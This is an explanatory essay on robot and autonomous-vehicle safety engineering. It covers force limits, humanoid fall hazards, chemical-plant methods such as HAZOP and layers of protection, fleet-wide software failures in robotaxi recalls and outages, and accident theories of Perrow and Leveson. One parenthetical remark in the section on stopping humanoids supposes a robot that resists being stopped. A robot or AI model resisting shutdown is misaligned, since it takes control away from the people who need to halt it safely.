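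Force sensing offers some protection against blades. Hamrikova and colleagues describe experiments in which the German Aerospace Center fitted a lightweight robot arm with tools such as a knife or screwdriver and drove it into lamb tissue and artificial skin, and in some tests against a human arm under controlled conditions. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. When force and speed limiting was switched on, the researchers observed no injuries. They still concluded that robots working near people should not have sharp-edged tools. Their caution is reasonable, because a controlled test covers only a few speeds and angles, and a robot in a kitchen could hit someone at many others.

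A hot pan carried by a robot burns at the lightest touch, even after the robot has stopped, so limiting force and pressure doesn't prevent the injury. ISO (2025) excludes loads such as molten metal and acids from the part of ISO 10218 that covers complete robot installations, so whoever sets up the job must deal with those hazards another way. One option is to restrict where the tool can go. The robot in *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* has speed and torque limits, but its designers also confine it to a region above the cutting board.

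For similar reasons, the 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, meaning a particular robot with a particular tool doing a particular job, can be collaborative. At a Moscow chess tournament, for example, a robot broke a seven-year-old's finger, although its supplier said it had force limiting and should have stopped on contact. Hamrikova and colleagues report that the robot had a rigid gripper and no sensors to detect people, and that the risk assessment had not allowed for a child's unpredictable behaviour.

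### When stopping is dangerous

Even a fixed arm can be dangerous after it stops. It may sag under its own weight when the power fails, so the 2025 edition requires it to hold its position. But if the arm has pinned somebody against a post, holding its position keeps them pinned. Designers can handle both problems with brakes and a way to move the arm by hand.

A two-legged robot is harder to stop safely because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the average humanoid's height as 163 centimetres and its weight as 66 kilograms. If a robot of that size loses power, it may fall on a toddler or an elderly person. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall could be worse than the hazard that prompted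 the stop. It could release several hundred joules, compared with the 1.6 joules that the chest could absorb in the example above.

Machine designers already distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop first. A humanoid could use a controlled stop to crouch or sit down, perhaps with a spare battery in case the main one failed. This would not help if the fault was in the balance software, because the robot would need that software to crouch. (It also assumes that the robot does not resist being stopped, which is a separate problem.)

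A driverless car doesn't fall over when it stops, but the way it stops can still injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and came to a halt. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

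Pulling over is often sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but here it was disastrous, and staying put would have been much safer. A press can stop safely without a world model, but the taxi's safe state depended on where the pedestrian was, and its world model was wrong about that.

Like robots, airliners and some chemical reactors can't simply be switched off, because they need continued control to reach a safe state. An airliner has to keep flying until it lands, so it carries duplicate systems and can continue on one engine if the other fails. The reactors need cooling and stirring to keep a heat-producing reaction under control, and a power cut could make the reaction run away, so their designers provide backup power or a way of quenching the reaction.

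The precedents show that other machines have this problem too, but their solutions may not transfer easily to robots. An airliner that loses both engines at cruising altitude can glide for many minutes, whereas a humanoid that loses its balance hits the floor in about a second. Unlike an aircraft, a humanoid in a shop also has no trained crew and spends much of its time near bystanders.

### A standard for robots that balance

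No published ISO safety standard covers industrial robots that have to balance actively. BSI, the British standards body, says in its notice of a proposed standard for them that the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving about, and the standard for service robots does not apply in factories.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill part of this gap. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that the project was approved in May 2025 and that publication was planned for around May 2028. It had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026. According to ISO, the draft covers mobile robots that could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it does not cover dangerous loads such as molten metal.

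Manufacturers may not wait for the standard. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028. Even if the standard arrives on time, manufacturers will probably have designed the first of these robots without it.

For now, the safest option is to keep people and humanoids apart, though this defeats much of the purpose of a robot that can work in human spaces. Prather and Keller also mention soft contact points, low centres of gravity, airbags and overhead gantries to catch a falling robot. They describe a form of separation monitoring in which the robot plants both feet and stands almost still when somebody comes close, ideally in a pose from which it would fall away from that person. The protected zone might have a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted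 for its movement.

Adding 1.63 metres for a fall to the earlier 1.19-metre gap gives a rough figure of 2.82 metres. Prather and Keller offer their zone as an illustration, not a recommendation, but a robot that needed that much room could hardly pass anyone in a corridor. They also warn against picking convenient clauses from existing standards, because the force limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on a robot that stays upright when its joints stop.

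### The method test

Engineers seem to have successfully extended the established methods to fixed factory arms, so the danger of these arms does not differ in kind if the test is whether those methods still work. They can calculate the gap needed between people and the arm, measure the contact forces and assess the tool separately. This judgement rests more on the engineering than on injury data, because the accident counts do not separate fenced arms from unfenced ones.

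The separation formula still holds when a learned component detects people, but engineers need a trustworthy value for the detection time. Prather and Keller complain that current standards do not come close to setting a target success rate for recognising people nearby. Without such a target, a manufacturer can calculate the separation distance precisely but not know how often it will be too small.

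Prather and Keller argue that performance levels, which are based on failures per hour, are a poor measure of balance, because whether a robot falls depends on what it is doing and where. It may trip on a cable even when every part is working. They propose measuring how often it succeeds at particular tasks, such as recovering from a push or carrying a load over uneven ground, but no standard tests for this exist yet. They also admit that there are too many situations to test them all, and that good results in a test may not carry over to real work.

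The car industry has already had to extend its methods to hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, which are the subject of its standard ISO 21448. A3's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, written by consultants who advise companies on moving between the two fields, argues that much of the safety process carries over but the reliability grades do not. A sensor suitable for a machine moving at 2 metres a second may be useless in a car travelling at 67 metres a second.

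Engineers have not finished extending the method to robots that balance or rely on learned detection, but it has not clearly failed for them. Someone who doubts that robots pose a different kind of danger can point to aircraft as evidence that engineers will succeed. An opponent can reply that aviation never had to certify a machine that might fall on a child walking past.

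## Do the safety methods of chemical plants work for robots?

Chemical engineers keep only small amounts of dangerous chemicals on site, search systematically for the ways an accident could start, and put several barriers between the first fault and the disaster. They developed these methods because toxic gas can drift over a whole town, and the fences and force limits that protect a person standing next to one machine would do little against it. The methods might help with robots too, because a robot that relies on a camera can go wrong in ways that no fence prevents, and because thousands of robots may run the same software and so share its faults.

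### Holding less

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. How the water got in is still disputed. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The reaction heated the tank, and most of its contents escaped as gas over the city. The official count is about 3,800 deaths, but estimates that include later deaths exceed 15,000. The gas also injured roughly half a million people.

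Six years earlier Trevor Kletz, a safety engineer at the British chemical company ICI, had published an article called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He advised holding less of a dangerous substance instead of adding more and more safety equipment around a large stock. This approach, known as inherent safety, also includes choosing a less dangerous substance, working at lower temperatures and pressures, and simplifying the plant. It fits Bhopal well, because methyl isocyanate was only an intermediate between the plant's raw materials and its product. With a different design, the workers could have used it up as they made it, but the company stored it because that was convenient.

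The nearest equivalent in a robot is the energy it carries. The 100-kilogram arm from the earlier example has 200 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres a second. Halving its speed cuts this to 50 joules, and halving the moving mass as well cuts it to 25. A mobile robot also carries energy in its battery. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery, which might suit a humanoid, holds 7.2 million joules, or 36,000 times the arm's original 200. A damaged lithium battery can release its energy as fire. Following Kletz's advice would mean using a smaller battery and charging it more often.

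A robot's load also affects how dangerous it is. A robot that serves lukewarm tea can't scald anyone, however badly its software fails. Inherent safety is particularly attractive for robots with learned components because it works even when the robot's model of its surroundings is wrong. But some tasks require the hazard. A robot that lifts patients out of bed needs enough strength to hurt them, much as a pesticide plant needs some poisonous ingredients.

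### Guide-words

Engineers at ICI also developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A small team, usually including somebody who designed the plant and somebody who will run it, goes through the drawings one section at a time. For each section, the team states what should happen, for example that cooling water flows to the reactor at 10 litres a second. It then combines this statement with a fixed set of guide-words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "no flow", the team asks what could stop the water, what the reactor would do without it, and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. The procedure is deliberately mechanical so that the team also considers deviations that sound unlikely. For example, applying another guide-word, "as well as", to the tank at Bhopal gives "water as well as methyl isocyanate".

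The same words work on a robot's actions. Suppose a hospital robot should hand a patient a cup of hot tea:

| Guide-word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The robot never lets go of the cup | The patient pulls and spills the tea |
| More | The arm moves too far | The cup hits the patient's face |
| Less | The gripper holds too weakly | The cup falls on the bed |
| As well as | The arm also catches the patient's drip line | The needle comes out |
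| Part of | The robot brings the cup without its lid | A small spill becomes a scald |
| Reverse | The robot takes the cup back while the patient is drinking | The tea spills on the patient's chest |
| Other than | The robot gives the cup to the wrong patient | Somebody who can't swallow safely chokes |
| Early | The robot lets go before the patient has a grip | The cup falls |

Ordinary engineering can deal with several of these problems. A force sensor in the gripper can detect whether the patient has taken the weight of the cup, so that the robot lets go at the right moment. Giving the cup to the wrong patient is harder to prevent, because the robot has to recognise who is in the bed.

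McDermid and colleagues at the University of York include a modified HAZOP for perception in their safety process. It covers deviations caused by the limits of the sensors, including bad conditions around them, and by the learned model that interprets the readings. Either can put an error into the robot's world model and so lead to a dangerous decision. For example, a robot that serves tea to a patient has to locate her hand. The guide word "no" might mean that steam from the tea fogs the camera. "Other than" might mean that the learned model mistakes a fold in the blanket for a hand, and the robot lets go of the cup above it. The process analyses decisions separately, which should identify the risk that the robot correctly detects that the patient is asleep but still gives her the tea.

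### No complete list

A HAZOP team in a plant works through a list of possible deviations. If the plant has 200 sections, each with five quantities to check, such as flow and pressure, applying seven guide-words to each quantity gives 7,000 deviations. At five minutes each, the review takes about 580 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work.

Suppose that ten features of a hospital room affect whether the robot can hand over the cup safely, such as the light, the patient's posture and the objects on the floor, and that each has four possible states. There are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, and at five minutes each the team would need more than 40 years of full-time work. The team could save time by grouping similar combinations, but it would still miss any feature that nobody had thought of.

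McDermid and colleagues accept this. They think the only realistic way to identify hazards is one scenario at a time, and they mention the concern that the scenarios may not be sufficient. They also think it unrealistic to assume that a robot will always stay within its operating domain, the set of conditions in which its designers intended it to work safely. Their process has a separate phase for what the robot should do outside that domain, when handing control back to a person may not be feasible.

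Plants have a further advantage over robots, because their engineers can usually treat a situation as dangerous until they have shown it to be safe. If the temperature in a reactor leaves its normal range, the safety system shuts the reactor down, and nobody needs to know why it happened. A robot on a busy street constantly meets situations that differ slightly from anything its designers tested, so the same rule would keep stopping it. In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) describes risk models that label some of a robot's possible situations as safe and others as dangerous, but often leave many unlabelled. Gleirscher treats the unlabelled situations as safe until engineers find a danger, because treating them as dangerous can be too restrictive.

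A plant's list of hazards can be wrong too, so the contrast is not absolute. At Flixborough in England in 1974, engineers removed a damaged reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, without properly checking the design. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people. Plants now review modifications before making them, and a robot's manufacturer could do the same before each software update. But retraining a learned component may change how the robot behaves in any situation, whereas a new pipe changes one part of the plant's drawing.

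### Barriers and their grades

Some deviations will happen despite the study, so a plant also has protection layers, each meant to stop an accident even if the others fail. A reactor might have a control system that regulates its temperature, an automatic shutdown system, and a relief valve that vents the contents to a safe tank. The shutdown system has its own sensors, computer and valves, so that a fault in the control system doesn't disable both.

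Engineers grade the shutdown system by safety integrity level (SIL), a four-level scale on which each level is ten times stricter than the one below. For a safety function that the plant rarely needs, the grade depends on how often the function fails when needed. For one in frequent or constant use, the grade depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
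|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers decide which grade they need by using layer of protection analysis, which estimates how often a fault will get past every barrier and cause an accident. They multiply the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each layer fails. Suppose the reactor dangerously overheats once in ten years, and the shutdown system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100 when needed. The accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or one accident in 100,000 years.

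### When barriers fail together

That multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several layers together. For example, a flood might reach two layers, or a technician might calibrate the sensors in both wrongly.

If 5% of each layer's failures have a shared cause, the probability that a shared cause makes both layers fail is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The probability that both fail on the same occasion from separate causes is (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00009. The total is 0.00059, compared with 0.0001 for fully independent layers, so the accident rate is about six times as high, or one accident in 17,000 years.

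A third layer of the same quality would reduce accidents to one in 10 million years only if it were independent of the others. If the same shared cause also disabled the third layer, there would be one accident in about 20,000 years, hardly better than with two layers.

Bhopal had at least four protection layers on paper. A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank cold, a scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas, a flare should have burned what got through, and water sprays should have knocked down the rest. If each had failed independently one time in ten, all four would have failed together once in 10,000 times. But the company had switched off the refrigeration, the flare was out of service for repairs, the scrubber could not cope with so much gas, and the sprays did not reach high enough. The plant was losing money and had cut back on staff and maintenance, which weakened several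 barriers at once. (The calculation also leaves out system accidents, in which no single part fails but the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw.)

Robots can easily have the same problem. Imagine a robot with a controller that plans its movements and a separate safety monitor that stops it if somebody is in the way. If both use the same camera, dirt on the lens disables both. If they have separate cameras but use the same trained model to recognise people, both may miss a child in an unusual costume. With the figures from the reactor example, the accident rate depends on how many of their failures the two have in common:

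| Failures with a shared cause | One accident in |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 years |
| 5% | 17,000 years |
| 50% | 2,000 years |
| All | 1,000 years |

In the last row, the monitor adds nothing because it fails whenever the controller does. Training two different models would probably help, but if both learned from similar pictures, they might still have trouble with the same people. Finding the shared percentage requires testing both models on the same difficult cases and counting how often they fail together, because data sheets don't list it.

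*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous sites, recommends a different kind of second layer: a simple "governor" that checks a learned classifier's output before it reaches the parts that move the robot. Engineers can analyse the governor more easily than the classifier. A governor could keep the robot below a safe speed whatever the learned component proposes. This follows the chemical plant's practice of separating control from shutdown, and it works well for limits that don't depend on recognising anything. But a governor that has to tell a child from a cardboard box needs perception of its own, which might fail in the same situations as the classifier.

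Even independent layers that are adequate in a plant may be far too weak for a robot, because a robot needs them much more often. The reactor overheats once in ten years, but if somebody steps into a hospital robot's path ten times a day, the robot needs its protection 3,650 times a year. Two independent layers that each fail once in 100 demands would let through 3,650 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.37 collisions a year, or one every two or three years. To reach one collision in 100,000 years, the layers together could fail only once in 365 million demands. Most of these collisions might be harmless if the robot was slow and light, which is another argument for Kletz's approach.

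### One defect in a whole fleet

A common cause can also affect separate machines. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls on one day. One was for cars that drove in closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not respond properly to people directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall appears to cover the company's entire fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. It had not found a permanent fix, so it kept its cars off freeways for the time being. The other recall followed a collision. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) describes a car that had been following a police officer's directions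 when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

An earlier recall shows how the closed-lane failures could occur in groups. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The report lists 3,871 cars and estimates that 100% have the defect. The estimate is often much lower when a recall concerns a badly made part, because only some of the parts are bad. Here every car had the defect because they all had the same software, although only those that met the cones went wrong.

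More sensors would not necessarily have helped. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and laser scanners, so the others can compensate if one fails. But if the software detects the cones and then gives something else priority, the shared cause of failure is the software's decision, and better information about the cones makes no difference.

Waymo also found it hard to remove the defect. In April, six of its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving, introduced mitigations and then resumed it, but the incident with the seven cars followed in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents came after further corrective action, and that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the cars from all the state's freeways.

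Other recalls followed a similar pattern. In December 2025 Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. All the affected cars had received new software by then, but according to The Straits Times most of the violations that NHTSA is now investigating happened after the fix. In May 2026 NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) gives the number of cars as 3,791.

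Any list of driving hazards would include school buses, floods, road works and hand signals. The problems arose from details, such as how a car that is avoiding something else perceives cones in the next lane. The recalls therefore support the view of McDermid and colleagues that engineers discover a robot's hazards scenario by scenario, sometimes on the road.

They do not show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, and describes the cars as relatively safe. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both claims can be true even if the cars share a defect, because an average doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. Suppose 4,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering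 a closed lane on a given day. An average of four will do so each day, and usually between one and eight. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis could have the same average if none entered the lane on 99 days and 400 did on the hundredth, which would be much worse for a crew working there.

A software update can also reach the whole fleet quickly, whether it fixes a fault or introduces a new one. Waymo can update its cars remotely, while the owner of 4,000 presses with a faulty guard has to repair them one at a time.

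### Cars that stop together

The cars in the construction zones failed to stop when they should have. Gleirscher uses a car airbag to distinguish this kind of failure from its opposite, a safety function that acts when it shouldn't. An airbag may fail to inflate in a crash, or it may inflate for no reason and hurt the driver. Needless shutdowns are also a problem in plants, where they cost money and operators have to restart the plant. A needless stop by a fleet can affect a whole city.

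On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu came to a halt in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that the police blamed a "system malfunction" and knew of no injuries. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

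凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site that is not based on an official investigation, reports that 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimum risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. Several cars behind them could not avoid a collision, and one passenger was stuck for almost two hours. If this account is right, the cars did what their designers intended, but the designers had chosen a poor safe state for a fast road. One car broken down in a middle lane is a familiar danger that police can deal with, but it is harder for them to reach a hundred at once in time.

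Three months earlier, on 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco had disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog of requests built up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for a reply.

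A layer of protection analysis of one car might count the remote staff as a separate layer. But the whole fleet shares these staff, so they become less reliable as more cars need them. If they can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get five, waits are short. If a power cut raises the number to 40 a minute, 1,200 requests will be waiting after an hour. A comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others during the actual power cut. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire. The cars would then block roads that need to be clear because of the same disaster.

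### When a fleet is as dangerous as a plant

None of these incidents was nearly as bad as Bhopal. The casualties there came from one stock of poison in one place, and no single robot contains anything that could harm as many people. Even a robotaxi crash on a freeway could probably kill only a handful of people.

A fleet could kill more if one trigger reached many machines before anybody could stop them. The number of deaths would be roughly

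D = N × s × d

where N is the number of machines, s is the share that the trigger reaches at about the same time, and d is the average number of people that each failing machine kills. If all of Waymo's 4,488 cars failed together while driving and one in 100 killed somebody, 45 people would die. That would be a terrible accident, but about 100 people die on American roads on an ordinary day. If a million humanoids fell over at the same moment and one in 1,000 killed somebody, there would be 1,000 deaths. With four million humanoids there would be 4,000, about the official toll at Bhopal.

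The figures for d are guesses, and most triggers are local. Cones on a freeway affect only the cars there, and a power cut affects one city. A trigger that reached a whole fleet would have to be something like a faulty update, a date that the software handles wrongly or the loss of a central computer. An attacker might also send every machine the same command, but deliberate attacks are a separate problem. So a fleet becomes comparable to a large plant when it has millions of machines close to people, and only for faults that reach most of them at once.

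The equivalent of Kletz's advice for robots is to run the same software on fewer of them at once. In the example above, if a company installed an update on 1% of a million humanoids and waited a week before updating the rest, a fault that showed up straight away would cause about ten deaths instead of 1,000. A staged update wouldn't help with a fault that stays hidden until a certain date. Running two independently developed versions would help with that, but each would need its own testing and would gather experience more slowly.

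The harm a robot fleet could do does not differ in kind from that of a chemical plant, because a plant has already killed thousands of people in one night. The closest thing to a new harm would be robots directly injuring people in many cities within the same minute. Mass-produced goods have spread defects widely before. Takata's faulty airbag inflators went into tens of millions of cars, but they killed people one at a time over many years. Computers have also failed together, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million of them in July 2024. A robot fleet could combine these old dangers in a new way, because a faulty update could spread as widely and make the robots strike people.

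The method test gives a more mixed result. Inherent safety applies to robots almost unchanged. Guide-words can be applied to a robot's actions and, with the York group's changes, to its perception. The arithmetic of layer of protection analysis still works, but it needs a figure for shared failures, which engineers rarely have for learned components, and the analysis has to cover the whole fleet as well as the single machine. Regulators have started to deal with shared dependencies. 凤凰网科技 reports that a final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires a driverless car to use its own systems to handle the loss of its remote connection.

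The lack of a complete list of hazards is the most serious gap. Engineers can reduce it by restricting where and when a robot operates, as California did with its ban, since a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. But Waymo and the DMV knew what to exclude only because cars had already driven into construction zones. The eleven closed-lane incidents that autumn revealed the problem without hurting anyone, whereas a chemical company can't wait for its first Bhopal to learn what to change. Robots keep that advantage only while a fleet's failures come a few at a time, which is a good reason to try each update on a few machines first.

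## Do robots fail in the way automated control systems fail?

Nobody has reported a broken part in the Waymo cars that drove between the cones in May 2026. Computers were causing accidents by sending harmful commands to working machines before driverless cars existed, and two rival theories explain those accidents. If the theories explain robot accidents equally well, robots probably don't hurt people in a new way.

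### Harm without a breakdown

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. It could aim a weak beam of electrons at the patient, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was dangerous if the target was not in place. Feitelson counts only 11 installed machines in lecture slides on the case. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the machines massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of the six died.

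In two of the Therac-25 accidents, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the software registered the correction and another didn't, so the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. An earlier model had hardware interlocks that prevented this, but the manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the first safety analysis did not cover the software at all, and when problems started, investigators looked only at the hardware. The manufacturer modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, after an overdose elsewhere. Three months later, a woman treated there developed red stripes on her hip, and the staff went on treating her without knowing the cause.

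Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, call the case fairly unusual because it involved coding errors. In most computer-related accidents, they write, the program meets its specification, but the specification omits something or mishandles a situation.

The Boeing 737 MAX is closer to this usual pattern. Boeing gave the airliner a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false reading soon after take-off, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people. Apart from the sensor, the system worked as specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within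 seconds, but before the first crash it had not described MCAS in their manuals.

Both machines acted on wrong data, the Therac-25 about its own settings and the airliner about the air around it.

### Perrow's pessimism and Leveson's reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are complex if parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. Coupling is tight if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time or slack to correct a mistake. Perrow held that systems with both properties will eventually have system accidents, and that nobody should build them if such an accident would be catastrophic.

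He doubted that safety devices would solve the problem because each one adds complexity. His examples include the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks Perrow is too pessimistic. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept his two dimensions and his criticism of backup devices, but object that backups are the only engineering remedy he considers. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control loosens the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Designers also don't have to foresee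 every cause of an accident to prepare for it, since lifeboats are needed whatever makes a ship sink.

Part of the disagreement is about what "unavoidable" means. Suppose each of 100 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a system accident every year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%. If a simpler design reduces the annual chance to 1 in a million, the figure falls to 0.5%. Perrow could still say that an accident will happen eventually, but the people living near the plants would be much safer. His theory gives no way to calculate either probability, so it can't show that simplifying the design is futile.

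### Leveson's method on a hospital robot

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. On her view, accidents happen when the people and computers in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, has four steps. Analysts first name the harm they want to prevent and the conditions that lead to it. They then draw the control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. Next they ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally why a person or computer might give an unsafe command.

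For a robot that delivers meals along hospital corridors, the harm is an injury, and the hazard is the robot moving towards somebody too fast to stop. The robot's computer commands the motors and brakes, and receives readings from a camera and a laser scanner. A remote operator can override the computer. Above them both, the hospital's managers set the speed limit and the delivery times, and receive incident reports.

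The command to brake can be unsafe in four ways:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | A patient has fallen in the corridor and the robot keeps going |
| It is harmful in itself | The robot stops in the path of a resuscitation team |
| It comes too early or too late | The robot brakes after it has reached the patient |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot releases its brakes on a ramp and rolls back |

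The analysts then follow the loop and find several reasons the robot might not brake for the fallen patient, none of which requires a component to break. The scanner's beam may pass above anyone lying on the floor. The software may mistake the patient for a bag of linen, which it treats as harmless. The remote operator may be looking at a frozen picture and tell the robot to carry on. The managers may have raised the speed limit to keep meals hot, without hearing about the nurses' near misses.

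The result is a set of limits for the designers to enforce. One might be that the robot must always be able to stop within the floor its sensors show to be clear. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance in metres is 0.3v + v²/2, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 1 metre per second, it needs 0.8 metres to stop. If its sensors show only half a metre of clear floor at a corner, it has to slow to about 0.74 metres per second. To obey this limit, the robot only has to detect that something is there, not identify it.

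The guide-words used for chemical plants would reveal some of the same problems, but Leveson's control loops also include the operator and the managers. Engineers cannot learn from either method how often a camera will miss somebody. Leveson's method also depends on safety constraints actually being enforced. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have.

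### Robots on Perrow's two dimensions

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) gives examples of Perrow's scheme. Most manufacturing is loosely coupled and fairly simple. Railways are tightly coupled, but their interactions are mostly simple. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since somebody else can teach if a professor is ill. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled.

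A fenced robot arm belongs with manufacturing. It repeats a known sequence, and if it stops, parts pile up but nobody is in danger. Most of the people hurt by these arms had gone inside the fence, which can be deadly but is a simple interaction.

A warehouse fleet is more complex. If one robot drops a box, the traffic software reroutes others, which may cause a jam elsewhere. How tightly the robots are coupled depends on how much slack the system has. Robots on a wide floor can usually wait, but some warehouses pack them onto a dense grid. In July 2021, three robots collided on the grid of an Ocado grocery warehouse in south-east London and started a fire. Shared software also couples the robots, as it did the robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan.

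A driverless car is closer to the nuclear plant. Its interactions are complex because it has to deal with whatever people do on the road, and its coupling is tight because the car may have only seconds to respond. A car that detects somebody 88 metres ahead reaches them in 4.4 seconds at 45 miles an hour, but in 7.9 seconds at 25. Perrow's advice to abandon the most dangerous systems would not apply to a single car, since one crash can't kill thousands, but it might apply to a very large fleet.

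These placements are judgements, and someone else might put the warehouse fleet closer to the railway. Perrow's scheme is more useful for asking what would loosen the coupling than for ranking machines.

Bianchi and colleagues extend the scheme to artificial intelligence by adding two properties, availability and incompleteness. Few people can build a nuclear reactor, but almost anyone can download and run a trained model, so failures can start in many places. A trained model is incomplete because it reaches only a certain level of accuracy and may do worse on data unlike its training data, whereas people expect a nuclear plant to work whenever conditions are normal.

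Incompleteness matters a great deal for robots. Engineers found something close to it in Waymo's cars, which drove well in most places but not past certain cones. Availability matters less because a robot also needs a body, which takes money and time to build, though cheaper hardware would make this less of an obstacle.

The paper is less convincing on coupling. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues judged that current AI was not tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another, and that AI was unlikely to kill anyone soon. Driverless cars were already an exception. Their software feeds the output of perception into prediction, and then into planning, and an Uber car had killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The paper recommends keeping coupling loose by asking a person to confirm an action. That could work for a warehouse robot, but there is no time to ask when a car is about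 to hit somebody.

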